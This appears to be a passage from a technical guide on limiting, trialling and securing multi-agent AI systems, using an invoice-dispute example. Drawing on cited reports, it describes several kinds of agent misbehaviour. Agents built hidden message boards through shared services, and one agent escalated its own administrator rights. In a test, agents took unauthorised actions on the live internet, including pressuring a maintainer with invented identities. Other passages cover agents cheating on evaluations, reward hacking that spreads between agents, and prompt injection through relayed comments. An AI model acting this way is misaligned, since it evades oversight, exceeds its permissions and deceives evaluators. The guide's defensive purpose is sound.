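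Versions of the product before 2.1.210 had a similar weakness in how workflows start. Typing the keyword "ultracode" in a prompt tells Claude to write a workflow for the task. In those versions, the keyword also worked in text from other sources, such as a comment on a proposed code change that a program had relayed into the conversation, so an outsider's comment could start a workflow with the session's permissions. The keyword now works only in prompts that a person types.

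A workflow in Claude Code can't stop halfway to ask staff to confirm a list of settlements. It pauses by itself only when an agent needs permission for an action or when it has to wait for a usage limit to reset. Anthropic advises running each stage as its own workflow if someone has to sign off between stages. This also lets the operator give each stage different permissions. The company could read and check the invoices in a session that blocks email and changes to the ledger. After staff had confirmed the results, a second session could carry out the settlements without access to the suppliers' documents.

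The same problem arises when an agent runs under an employee's account on their computer. NIST warns that the agent can then impersonate the employee and use all their access. It recommends confining local agents, for example in a tightly controlled container (a restricted environment for running programs).

When one agent starts another, the new agent should get no more access than the agent that started it, and should keep that access no longer. NIST mentions transaction tokens, a specification still in development, as a way to carry such limits along a chain of agents. The Australian Signals Directorate says that agents shouldn't be able to change their own permissions and that the system should record who granted each permission and who received it.

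### Shared services as hidden channels

Agents with no arrow between them can still exchange messages if they use the same service. OpenAI's report describes agents that the company ran in isolated environments, where they were supposed to work on separate tasks. OpenAI had given them a shared credential for an internal service they used to install software packages. Some of the agents began leaving notes for each other on the service, asking for files and information, and the notes grew into a message board. They didn't need to exploit a security flaw, because the shared credential gave them enough access.

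OpenAI later removed the shared credential from new workloads and restricted the requests agents could make. Agents soon found another way to leave messages through the same kind of service, and some used the new message board during a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Separate credentials make messages easier to trace and block, but agents can still communicate if one can write to a place that another can read.

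OpenAI found that agents used the message board mainly when they were stuck. Of the tasks discussed there, 93% came from the 22% that no model had ever solved. OpenAI also believes that the habit grew out of training in which agents had a proper tool for working together, so they learned that cooperation helps and sometimes cooperated where nobody intended it.

These agents were highly skilled at hacking, and OpenAI was testing them without its usual safeguards. An agent that reads invoices is much less likely to break into anything, but it could still leave a note in a shared folder, which takes no special skill. The operator should list every service that more than one agent can use, including file storage, caches, logs and the ledger's comment fields. Agents should have read-only access or separate copies wherever possible. This matters most for the checkers, because their votes are no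 longer independent if they can see one another's drafts. It also helps to give a stuck agent an acceptable way to stop, such as the reader's "cannot decide" status.

OpenAI describes these changes to its research network, several of which were still under way when it published the report:

- It is limiting outbound connections to approved destinations and closing indirect routes through shared services, cloud systems and private links.
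- High-risk workloads can't reach the internet directly or through another system. For specific purposes, they may use a service that provides cached internet content.
- Network gateways and independent firewalls enforce these limits, and further controls are meant to stop workloads from changing their own boundaries.
- High-risk code runs in virtual machines, which separate it from the host computer. One layer of network isolation surrounds each sandbox, and a second protects the wider cluster of computers.
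- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that these workloads can still reach.

The second layer is there in case the first fails. A smaller company can apply the same idea by giving the readers no internet tool and using a firewall to block outbound connections from the machines they run on. It should then check whether any service the readers use has its own internet access.

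### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance on agents' access so far consists of recommendations, open questions and drafts. The joint guidance led by the Australian Signals Directorate is the most detailed, but it imposes no legal duties. It leaves many practical decisions to the operator:

| Subject | Recommendation | What the operator must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Give each agent its own keys and list it in a registry. Deny access to any agent not listed. | Whether 600 identical readers need one entry or 600 |
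| Credentials | Make them expire when the job is complete. | How long a job may take |
| Access | Allow the minimum that the task requires, and check it at every request. | What that minimum is |
| Messages between agents | Set strict boundaries where one agent hands work to another. | Which fields may pass |
| Human approval | Require it before any high-impact action. | Which actions count as high-impact |

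NIST is still working out its own advice. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public questions instead of setting requirements. For example, they asked how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do, and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection. They left the risk assessment to each organisation. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). In October, NIST followed its August post with another, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

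Permissions are easier to set for the invoice system than in the case that concerns NIST, because a reader agent only has to open a known set of files and return a few fields. An agent that can choose its own tools or write its own programs is much harder to restrict in advance. For such agents, the joint guidance recommends starting with little access and adding more in stages.

Two other US documents deal with related problems. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a draft open for comment until 18 December 2026, lists attacks on agent systems and ways to reduce them. It can help an operator name and look up a threat. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, the first of which is to put technical controls in place. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it may also apply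 to those that deploy them. It counts an action as a control incident only if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it. This excludes cases where an agent obeys a supplier's injected instruction, so the company's own incident rules should cover them.

The joint guidance also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. The model's original design, in which one agent changes the ledger and emails suppliers, doesn't fit that description. The changed design comes closer, because the agents only propose settlements, and a program or a member of staff carries them out. But the readers still handle contracts and prices that the company may consider sensitive. Before giving the readers any access, the operator has to decide whether those documents may go to the agents and the model provider.

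## Limiting rate, cost and scope

Permissions determine what an agent can do, but not how often. An agent that may open one invoice can open it 15,000 times, and the company pays for every call. The operator also needs limits on speed, spending, and the number of records and actions. A program outside the agents has to enforce these limits.

### The agent that ran up a $50,000 bill

*AI risk and resilience* (2026), by Google's security consultancy Mandiant, reports one such case, which did not involve an attack, and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) gives the details. A financial company's agent reconciled anomalies in the accounting ledger and had permission to read and change the billing databases. When the agent came across a corrupted null, the tool it used to format the record failed, and the agent kept trying to correct the record instead of stopping.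 In less than an hour, it made more than 15,000 calls, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions.

That is at least four calls a second, at about $3.30 each. A $100 limit, checked before every call, would have stopped the agent after 30 calls, or about seven seconds. Churchill recommends such a check, and says an agent should refer errors to a person when it can't resolve them. But a spending limit wouldn't have protected the databases, because even 30 calls might have included harmful changes.

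### Nine things to limit

The last column gives values for the corrected invoice system, in which ordinary programs replace the planner and the writer.

| Limit on | Where to enforce it | At the limit | Invoice system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents per run | Runtime | No further agent starts | 7,200 |
| Concurrent agents | Runtime | The next agent waits | 16 |
| Attempts per agent | Runtime | The dispute goes to staff | 2 |
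| Tokens per attempt | Program that calls the model | The attempt ends without an answer | 150,000 |
| Money per run | The same program, with the provider's spend limit as a backup | No further model call starts | $600 |
| Time per attempt | Runtime | The attempt ends and its credential expires | 15 minutes |
| Calls to outside services | Program that carries out tool calls | The call waits or fails | 20 per agent, two emails a minute |
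| Records touched | Ledger service | The service refuses the request | The 600 listed invoices |
| Irreversible actions | `settleOnce` | The dispute goes to staff | One offer per invoice in each round |

The first six mainly protect the company's money and computers. The last two matter more to suppliers, because a system can make an expensive mistake while using very few tokens.

### The worst case for the invoices

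The most that a run can cost is the product of its limits. The model's original design allows any number of rounds, so it has no worst case. If the operator allows five rounds, and the runtime makes up to six attempts at each call, as Claude Code does when an agent stalls, the calculation is:

```
rounds × calls per round × attempts × tokens per attempt × price per token
  5    ×      2,402      ×    6     ×      40,000       ×   $0.000003    =  $8,647
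```

One round costs $288 and five rounds cost $1,441, so most of this figure comes from the retries. With 16 agents running at a time and three minutes per call, one round takes about 7.5 hours. The worst case would take 225 hours, or more than nine days.

Each row below changes one thing and leaves the rest as it was:

| Change | Attempts in total | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72,060 | $8,647 |
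| Three rounds instead of five | 43,236 | $5,188 |
| One checker instead of three | 36,060 | $4,327 |
| Two attempts instead of six | 24,020 | $2,882 |
| One round instead of five | 14,412 | $1,729 |
| One attempt instead of six | 12,010 | $1,441 |

Allowing only one attempt lowers the worst-case cost the most, but then every brief network fault sends a dispute to staff. Two attempts are a good compromise, because if 5% of attempts fail at random, both fail for only one call in 400, or about six calls per round. With two attempts, three rounds and no planner or writer agent, the worst-case cost is $1,728.

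Retries in different parts of a system multiply. If the script also repeated every failed call once, the six attempts would become 12 and the worst-case cost would double to $17,294. The reviewer should look for retries in the script, the runtime and the software that contacts the model provider.

The number of concurrent agents doesn't appear in the formula, because it affects only how fast the system spends money. With 16 agents, the invoice system spends about $38 an hour. With 256, the most that Claude Code allows, it would finish a round in 28 minutes and spend $614 an hour. A low limit on concurrent agents gives staff more time to notice a fault.

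The formula can also understate the worst case because it uses an average of 40,000 tokens per attempt, not a maximum. If each attempt could use 150,000 tokens, the worst case for the original five rounds and six attempts would be $32,427. A hard limit on total spending avoids this problem because it holds however many rounds, retries or tokens the agents use. A $600 limit lowers the worst case more than any change in the table.

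### How a rate limiter works

A rate limiter restricts how many actions can happen in a given time. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a common method called a token bucket. The "tokens" here are permits, not the word fragments that a model processes. For the invoice system's emails, it could work like this:

1. The bucket starts with 20 permits, which is the most it can hold.
2. A program adds two permits a minute, unless the bucket is full.
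3. Each email uses up one permit.
4. If the bucket is empty, the next email waits.

Sending 600 emails would take just under five hours. If a fault made the system send emails without pause, at most 40 would go out in the first ten minutes. The limiter would still allow 2,900 over a full day, so the system also needs a limit on the total number of emails.

Model providers limit their customers in a similar way. Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* lists separate per-minute limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens, which apply to a whole organisation. With 16 agents, the invoice system would use about 213,000 tokens a minute, and the company should check that this leaves enough for its other systems. Bursts can also cause errors, because the provider may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second. The error includes how long to wait, and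 an orchestrator that retries immediately will waste its remaining attempts.

### How a circuit breaker works

A rate limiter slows down working and failing calls alike. A circuit breaker stops calls after repeated failures, much as an electrical one cuts the current. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* describes three states, which for the invoice system could work as follows:

1. While the breaker is closed, calls go through and a program counts recent failures.
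2. After ten failures within five minutes, the breaker opens. New calls now fail immediately, at no cost, and a ten-minute timer starts.
3. When the timer runs out, the breaker is half-open and lets one call through as a test.
4. If the test call succeeds, the breaker closes and the count returns to zero. If it fails, the breaker opens again and the timer restarts.

The right threshold depends on the normal failure rate. About 27 calls finish every five minutes, and at a 5% failure rate one or two of them fail, so ten failures in that time almost certainly have a common cause. Suppose the model provider has an outage that makes every agent fail at the end of its work. The breaker opens at the tenth failure, while 15 other agents are still running, so the company loses at most 25 attempts, or $3. Without a breaker, six attempts at every call would cost $1,729 and produce no results.

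With fan-out, the 15 agents still running will also fail, and if each failure restarted the timer, the breaker would stay open longer than necessary. AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* recommends letting the first failure set the timer. It also recommends that administrators be able to open or close the breaker themselves, which would let staff hold back emails without stopping the readers.

The breaker must count the right failures. The accounting agent's paid calls may all have succeeded. If so, a breaker that counted only failed paid calls would never have opened. It would have opened if it had counted the formatting tool's failures or repeated attempts at the same record. In the invoice system, two failures on one invoice should send that invoice to staff while the other 599 continue, and ten failures across different invoices should stop the whole system.

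### Hard and advisory limits in Claude Code

A hard limit stops work, whatever the agents do. An advisory limit only gives advice or a warning. Claude Code's workflows have both:

| Limit | Value | Effect | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrent agents | 16 by default, adjustable from 1 to 256 | The runtime runs no more at the same time | Hard |
| Agents per run | 1,000 | The runtime allows no more in that run | Hard |
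| Items per `parallel()` or `pipeline()` call | 4,096 | The runtime rejects a longer list with an error | Hard |
| Size guideline | Fewer than 5, 10 or 50 agents, or no guideline | Claude takes it into account when it writes the script | Advisory |
| "Large workflow" warning | More than 25 agents or a projected 1.5 million tokens | A warning appears and the run continues | Advisory |

The error for long lists is sensible because, as Anthropic explains, shortening the list instead would drop part of the work with no signal to the script.

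The 1,000-agent limit stops a runaway loop, but it doesn't limit how much the agents spend. It also applies to each run separately. A company that split one round of 2,402 calls into three runs would have a combined limit of 3,000 agents, and a faulty program that kept starting new runs would have no overall limit.

The warning is of little use for the invoices. At the example's price, 1.5 million tokens cost $4.50, so every normal round would trigger it, and staff would soon ignore it.

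Users can also turn on ultracode, the keyword that requests a workflow, for every substantial task in a session. This removes three checks:

- The "Large workflow" warning no longer appears.
- The limit on concurrent subagents no longer applies to those that Claude starts directly, outside a workflow.
- In auto mode, Claude Code doesn't ask the user to approve the first workflow.

According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, Claude normally can't start another subagent while 20 are running. Subagents can start their own subagents, up to three layers deep, and there is no limit on how many Claude starts over a whole session. To block ultracode through its central settings, a company has to turn off workflows altogether.

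A company that builds its own system with Anthropic's software kit for agents has to set some limits itself. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* lists settings that cap the number of tool-use turns and the budget in dollars, but neither is capped by default.

### Budgets that don't stop the spending

A setting called a budget may only report money already spent. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes an agent with full access to its operator's Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. Its task was to scan a small hobbyist network, which a $5-a-month server could probably have done. The agent set up five large servers, then duplicated them by repeatedly applying the same template. The operator found out a day later, when AWS charged $6,531.30 to their card. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. AWS's budget tools rely on billing data that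 can be up to 24 hours old.

Attackers can exploit the same gap. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* reports that someone used a consultant's exposed key to make more than 60,000 requests overnight.

The cloud provider's activity log records a new server within minutes, sooner than a spending alert would reveal it, so InfoQ recommends alerts on actions instead. Blocking expensive types of server is better still, because the agent's request then fails and nobody has to respond to an alert.

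Budgets that run alongside the agents react sooner, but the operator should ask five questions about them:

1. Do the agents share the budget? In Docker's *Budget*, the manual for one such tool, all agents under the same budget draw on one amount. If each of the 2,402 agents had its own dollar, the run could spend $2,402.
2. When does the program check it? Docker's checks come between turns, so a turn that has already started can exceed the limit. In a test described in LinuxJedi's *When the docs fall short*, a Claude Code run with a one-cent budget cost about eight cents. With many agents at work, each may add its own excess.
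3. How does it know the price? Docker's tool counts a model without a listed price as free. Anthropic's *Track cost and usage* warns that its dollar figures are estimates and may differ from the bill.
4. When does it start again from zero? In Anthropic's kit, resuming a session gives it a fresh budget. A script that resumed a $600 run three times could spend $2,400.
5. What does a time limit measure? Docker's adds up the time that agents spend working, so 16 agents in parallel would use up eight hours in 30 minutes.

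The provider's spend limit is a useful backup, because a bug in the company's code can't bypass it. Anthropic lets customers set a limit for the whole organisation or for a single workspace, and refuses further requests once spending reaches the limit. If the invoice system has its own workspace with its own limit, a fault there won't use up the money for everything else.

### When a limit stops a run halfway

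A limit can work as intended and still leave a task partly done. When an agent built with Anthropic's kit reaches its budget, it returns an error instead of a final answer, and Claude Code stops any subagents still running in the background. Any changes the agents have already made to files and records remain.

Some limits pause a run. A workflow that reaches the usage limit of a Claude subscription can wait and continue after the limit resets, but only in an interactive session, only if the reset is less than 24 hours away, and at most twice. Otherwise, the affected agents fail. A workflow that paused during an interactive test may therefore fail when it runs unattended.

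The corrected invoice script starts settling disputes only after it has read and checked all of them. A $250 limit would stop it late in the first round, with roughly 500 checked proposals and no settlements. If the script kept the proposals only in memory, the company would have to pay for them again. It should save each one as soon as the checkers finish, and the next run should handle each invoice according to how far it got:

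| Where the invoice stopped | What the next run should do |
|---|---|
| Nobody had started it | Process it as usual |
| A reader or checker was working on it | Discard the unfinished answer and start again |
| The checkers had approved it | Compare the ledger record's version, then settle it |
| The ledger had changed, but the email was unconfirmed | Let `settleOnce` look up the saved offer, or ask staff if the result is unclear |

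Two spending thresholds would help the script avoid stopping partway through a dispute. At $580, it could stop starting new disputes and finish those in progress, and at $600 it would stop all model calls. If 16 disputes are in progress, finishing them costs about $8. The final count of outcomes uses no model, so it should run even after the budget runs out, with "not started" as one of the outcomes. The result should also include which limit stopped the run. Docker's tool reports this and doesn't continue until someone changes the configuration.

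### Limits that leave room for normal work

A limit set too low stops legitimate work, and staff may switch the limit off. The operator can avoid this by basing limits on measurements from trial runs, such as the 99th percentile, which is the value that 99% of calls stay below.

Each invoice needs four calls, so stopping a small share of calls affects a larger share of invoices. If the operator set the token limit at the 95th percentile of call length, and long calls occurred independently, at least one call would hit the limit on 18.5% of invoices, or 111 of the 600. At the 99th percentile, 24 invoices would be affected. These would probably be the disputes with the longest contracts, which may also be the most valuable.

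Percentiles from small trials are uncertain. In a trial with 200 disputes, only the two readers that used the most tokens lie above the 99th percentile. If that percentile were 110,000 tokens, a limit of 150,000 would leave some room for longer documents while still stopping an agent in a loop. The operator can first run the system with the limit set to "record only" to see which calls it would have stopped. The hard limit on spending should stay in force during this test.

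The budget for the whole run can be closer to the expected cost, because long and short calls balance out. If the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is 30,000 tokens per call, the total for 2,400 independent calls varies by about 1.5%. Even if all four calls on an invoice were always long or short together, the total would vary by about 3%.

The number of disputes that stay open is much harder to predict. If 300 remain for the second round and 100 for the third, the readers and checkers process a total of 1,000 disputes, which costs $480. The $600 limit is 25% higher than that. With 16 agents running, each limited to 150,000 tokens, the run could exceed $600 by at most $7.20. If every supplier rejected every offer, three rounds would cost $864, so the run would stop before the end. The operator could then find out why the suppliers are rejecting the offers before deciding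 whether to spend more.

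## Trial runs before the system gets real authority

Permissions and limits restrict the agents, but the operator needs a trial to see how they behave within those restrictions. A trial can give the system authority in stages, starting with none. The operator should write down the condition for leaving each stage before the stage begins, because a disappointing result is easy to explain away afterwards.

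### Four stages

| Stage | What is real | Invoice system | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tools | Only the agents | 30 invented disputes, a fake ledger and a fake mailbox | Every planted fault ends as it should, and every dispute has an outcome |
| Dry run on recorded data | The documents | 300 old disputes; a program records each entry and email but carries out none | No serious error |
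| Small slice with human confirmation | The disputes, and each action once a person confirms it | 60 of the 600 invoices | Staff find no serious error, and every entry and email matches what they confirmed |
| Larger slice with rollback ready | Everything | 200 more of the 600 | No serious error, and staff have successfully reversed a test entry |

The system does not process the remaining 340 invoices until the operator approves the full run. If a stage reveals a serious error, staff fix the cause and repeat the stage with new cases. Reusing the same 60 disputes would not show whether the patched system can handle others.

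The first two stages are cheap. At $0.48 per invoice, the invented disputes cost about $14 and the recorded ones $144. The invented disputes help find faults in the code, such as a loop that never ends, but they contain only the difficulties that somebody thought of. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes an agent that screened new customers at a Vietnamese bank in shadow mode, processing cases without its results taking effect. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a rule for converting names dropped the accents from Vietnamese ones, a fault that a test with invented names like "John Smith" would not have revealed.

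Recorded data can't show how suppliers react to the system's offers, because suppliers wrote the old emails in reply to offers from staff. The third stage is therefore the first proper test of the second and third rounds. Confirming the 60 settlements takes about three hours. For some of them, staff could work out their own settlement before looking at the system's, so that its proposal doesn't influence them.

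In the fourth stage, staff confirm only the large settlements, and the company relies on being able to undo the rest. Staff can reverse a ledger entry but can't recall a sent email, so a program could hold each email until the next morning to give them time to cancel it.

### What must match the real setting

A trial is evidence about the exact combination that ran: the model, the full prompts, the runtime, the tools, the permissions and the limits. In OpenAI's hacking tests, attacks could become far rarer with the company's production software and instructions. Agents that could reason for longer in those tests were more likely to probe their isolated environment and join the unsanctioned message board. So if the invoice agents may use 150,000 tokens per attempt in the real run, a trial that stops them at 40,000 could miss what they do when they are stuck.

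The trial's load should also match that of the real run. A simulated run with 600 invented disputes costs $288 and shows whether the rate limits, the circuit breaker and the final count still work with 16 agents running at once.

A trial on recorded data needs to hide the outcome from the agents. NIST calls it solution contamination when an agent solves a test with information it wouldn't have in the real setting. A reader agent that can see the final ledger entry for an old dispute may copy it. The trial should therefore use each record as it stood when the dispute was open, without later emails or credit notes.

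Telling agents not to look for the answer does not reliably stop them. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 records. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Even then, eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and some of the cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) advises evaluators to search actively for cheating. For the invoices, staff could read the full traces of a few correct settlements as well as the traces of the wrong ones.

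### Keeping the trial away from live systems

A trial can do real harm if its agents can reach real systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found this out in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent submitted a harmful code change to an open-source project, then invented several identities to press a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

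The agents didn't have to break out of anything to reach the internet, because AISI had left access on so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full abilities. Nobody had built monitoring for the test itself. The activity began on 25 July, and the security team noticed it on 28 July, when general monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network.

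With the invoices, the likelier accident is a faulty script that emails 300 suppliers during a "test". For the first two stages, the company can take these precautions:

- Use separate machines, with a firewall that allows connections only to the model provider and the simulated services.
- Issue credentials that the live services don't accept. A setting such as `dryRun = true` in the script isn't enough, because a bug can bypass it.
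- Replace the suppliers' email addresses with addresses that the company controls.
- Before starting any agent, try to open the live ledger and email an outside address from a trial machine. Both attempts should fail.
- Watch for blocked connections during the run, and stop at the first one that nobody can explain.

In the third stage, `settleOnce` gets credentials for the live ledger and email service. The agents still don't.

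### Six faults to introduce

An uneventful trial says little about how the system copes with trouble, so the operator should cause some.

| Fault | How to introduce it | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing file | Remove the contract from a dispute that depends on it | The reader returns "cannot decide", and the dispute goes to staff |
| Wrong result from one agent | Replace a reader's proposal with full payment for goods that never arrived | A checker objects, and the settlement stops |
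| Duplicate message | Pass the same approved settlement to `settleOnce` twice | One ledger entry and one email |
| Slow service | Let the fake ledger make an entry at once but confirm it 20 minutes later | The program looks up the entry before it tries again |
| Hostile document | Add the false note from the finance director to an invoice | The proposal stays the same, and none of the note's text reaches another agent |
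| Impossible task | Supply two signed contracts with different prices and nothing to show which applies | The reader returns "cannot decide" and cites both contracts |

Agents don't respond the same way every time, so each fault needs to be tested several times. Test files shouldn't have names that reveal the test, such as `injection_test.pdf`. Combining faults, such as a slow ledger and a duplicate message, is also useful because retrying a slow request may create the duplicate.

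Planted errors are also the only practical way to test the checkers. If 2% of the readers' proposals contain a serious error, 60 invoices will produce one or two, and the 300 recorded disputes only about six. The operator can save those six, have staff write similar ones, and mix them all with sound proposals to see how many the three checkers catch together.

### Why one task should be impossible

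OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

The habit had started with more ordinary work. In May, during training, one agent had to complete a spreadsheet that relied on several Google Drive links, but it had no internet access, so it tried to trick the internal package service into fetching the files. Four days later, another agent was missing a protein database file and left a note on the same service asking other agents to upload it. A third agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, which the site had no way to set. It found that its browser had full administrator rights, used them to give itself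 the same rights, and changed the time directly. An agent handling an invoice dispute would face the same kind of obstacle if a contract were missing.

Impossible tasks don't fully explain the misbehavior. In some of AISI's runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the task's intended scope, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had all the instructions they needed. OpenAI's unsolved tasks were probably also the ones agents worked on longest, so the effects of difficulty and time are hard to separate.

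When a task is impossible, the system should stop and say so. Giving it an acceptable way to stop, such as the readers' "cannot decide", seems to help. *Principled interpretability of reward hacking*, a preliminary study of GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro playing chess and tic-tac-toe against a computer, found that the models cheated less when they had a viable alternative. The trial needs to count "cannot decide" as correct on disputes that can't be decided. It also needs to include enough solvable disputes, because a reader that always gives up would pass every impossible one.

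### Testing the design with a hostile agent

The planted faults above mostly come from outside the agents. A harsher test is to make one of the agents hostile. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026), in *MaMa*, built this into the design process, as a game between a meta-agent that designs the system and a meta-adversary that attacks it:

1. The meta-agent proposes a system: its agents, their tools, and which agents may message each other.
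2. The meta-adversary picks one agent and overwrites its instructions with malicious ones. It tries 25 attacks on each design and learns from the strongest so far.
3. Judge models rate the design's work without an attack and its safety under attack, each from 1 to 5.
4. The meta-agent sees the five strongest attacks and revises the design.

The design with the best combined score is selected. GPT-5.1 designed the systems, Qwen3 32B attacked them, and Llama 3.3 70B did the work inside them. The starting designs already used common defences, including least privilege for tools. The safety scores below are averages for the five strongest attacks. The last two columns come from a separate test in which the attacker had to make a particular agent take a specified action, and fixed rules determined whether the attack had succeeded.

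| Task | Safety under attack, starting design | Safety under attack, MaMa | Set attacks that succeeded, starting design | Set attacks that succeeded, MaMa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 1.66 | 3.81 | 56% | 17% |
| Personal assistant | 1.53 | 3.75 | 39% | 15% |
| Financial articles | 2.46 | 4.26 | 9% | 5% |
| Programming | 3.20 | 4.63 | 47% | 25% |

Without an attack, even the five worst of 25 runs of the starting designs averaged between 4.29 and 4.89, so a trial with only honest agents would have made them look safe. The improved designs did their normal work about as well as the starting designs, or better. Many of them required one agent to request each action, another to draft it and a third to approve it.

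The improvement is large, but attacks still succeeded against a quarter of the programming runs. The safety ratings depend on judge models, although these agreed well with people on 50 hand-labelled runs. The search also takes a lot of computation because it runs every design both with and without attacks. The attacker couldn't change the tools or the connections between agents. Safety often dropped steeply once the attacker controlled more than three agents. Designing for more attackers also lowered quality, with the personal assistant's score falling from 3.4 to 1.5 when Nöther and colleagues designed it to withstand three.

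That last weakness matters for the invoices because one hostile document reaches the reader and all three checkers. A document has less control over an agent than an attacker who rewrites its instructions, but it can influence all four agents at once. Without running the full search, the company can still replace the reader's prompt with a malicious one, then do the same with one checker and with all three, and record the worst entry that reaches the fake ledger.

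### A proposal for certification by simulation

Writing test cases by hand takes time, so Tuan and Sanyal propose generating them with a model. Their method starts from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's roles, rules and measures. For each rule, the model writes at least one case where the agent should apply it and one where the agent should detect a violation. The agent then works through the cases in an isolated environment, and a judge model marks the results. An agent that passes at least 95% of the cases receives a certificate. One that passes between 80% and 95% needs a person's approval, and one below 80% can't go live.

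Tuan and Sanyal mainly tested the first part, generating cases. They produced 1,800 scenarios for finance, insurance and healthcare in the United States and Vietnam, then checked them against 125 legal requirements and 25 planted faults. They later repeated the experiment with two more models, for a total of 5,400 scenarios.

| How the model wrote the scenarios | Requirements covered | Planted faults detected in a run |
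|---|---|---|
| From the agent's role and industry only | 41% | 48% |
| From a grid of user types and situations | 33% | 53% |
| From loose extracts of the ontology | 45% | 57% |
| From the full ontology | 48% | 40% |

The full ontology covered significantly more requirements than the grid, but not significantly more than the other two methods. It did not improve fault detection. The program that would run the simulations and the gate that would block a failed agent are still proposals. No agent in the pilot reached the 95% mark. Tuan and Sanyal haven't checked the pass marks against real incidents, and they leave teams of agents to future work. Tuan founded the company that develops the platform.

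Deriving tests from rules is sound, and the compliance matrix for the invoice system does this on a small scale. But if the generated scenarios miss half the requirements, a system could have a high pass rate and still break many of them. The operator should check which requirements have no test before looking at the pass rate.

### What a clean trial proves

Suppose that all 60 invoices in the small slice turn out well. If the true share of bad outcomes is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean trial would happen only 5% of the time:

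```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p ≈ 3 / n
```

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 60 invoices, the bound is 5%, so a trial with no bad settlements is still consistent with up to about 30 in 600.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound | Bad outcomes it allows in 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 30 |
| 300 | 1% | 6 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 3 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.6 |

The true number may well be zero. But the earlier estimate of 0.6 surviving errors assumed a rate of 0.1%, and the company would need 3,000 clean runs to support that rate, which is five times the number of invoices it has. So limits and reversible actions remain necessary even after a perfect trial.

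One bad outcome in 60 invoices raises the bound to about 8%, or 47 invoices in 600. The bound also assumes that staff recognise every bad outcome. If they notice only half, the bound for 60 apparently clean invoices is 10%.

The same arithmetic applies to the checkers. If they catch all of 60 planted errors, they could still be missing 5% of such errors.

### Why the runs are not independent

The 60 invoices share a model, a prompt and often a supplier, so they tend to succeed or fail together. In an extreme case, they come from six suppliers and the system gets either all or none of each supplier's invoices right. The trial then contains only six independent results, for which the exact formula gives an upper bound of 39%.

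Choosing the invoices at random from all 600 helps, because a sample of 60 would almost certainly include some from the supplier with unusual discount terms, which has 60 disputed invoices. A supplier with only six would be missing from about half of such samples, so the operator should add a few rare cases by hand and count them separately.

Runs that are meant to be separate can also affect each other through shared services. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages through a service shared by OpenAI's supposedly separate runs. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. One agent took most of the 19 unauthorised actions in a sustained effort, so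 the figure of 10 runs in 122 can't simply be treated as a rate for future runs.

Bad behaviour can also spread through work that agents share for good reasons. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. The agents could see a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, as did 34% of those who saw that an AI reviewer had rejected it. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those whose earlier record had been empty. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the others.

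A small trial can therefore miss a problem that needs only one agent to start it. If one agent in 500 would begin to cheat unprompted, a trial with 60 readers would probably contain none, while the full run has 600 readers and 1,800 checkers. The invoice agents don't see one another's drafts, which removes the most obvious way for cheating to spread. The operator should confirm this in the traces and clear all shared storage between trial runs. At least one simulated run should use the full number of agents and not clear the shared storage, to match the real run.

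### Changing the model changes the risk

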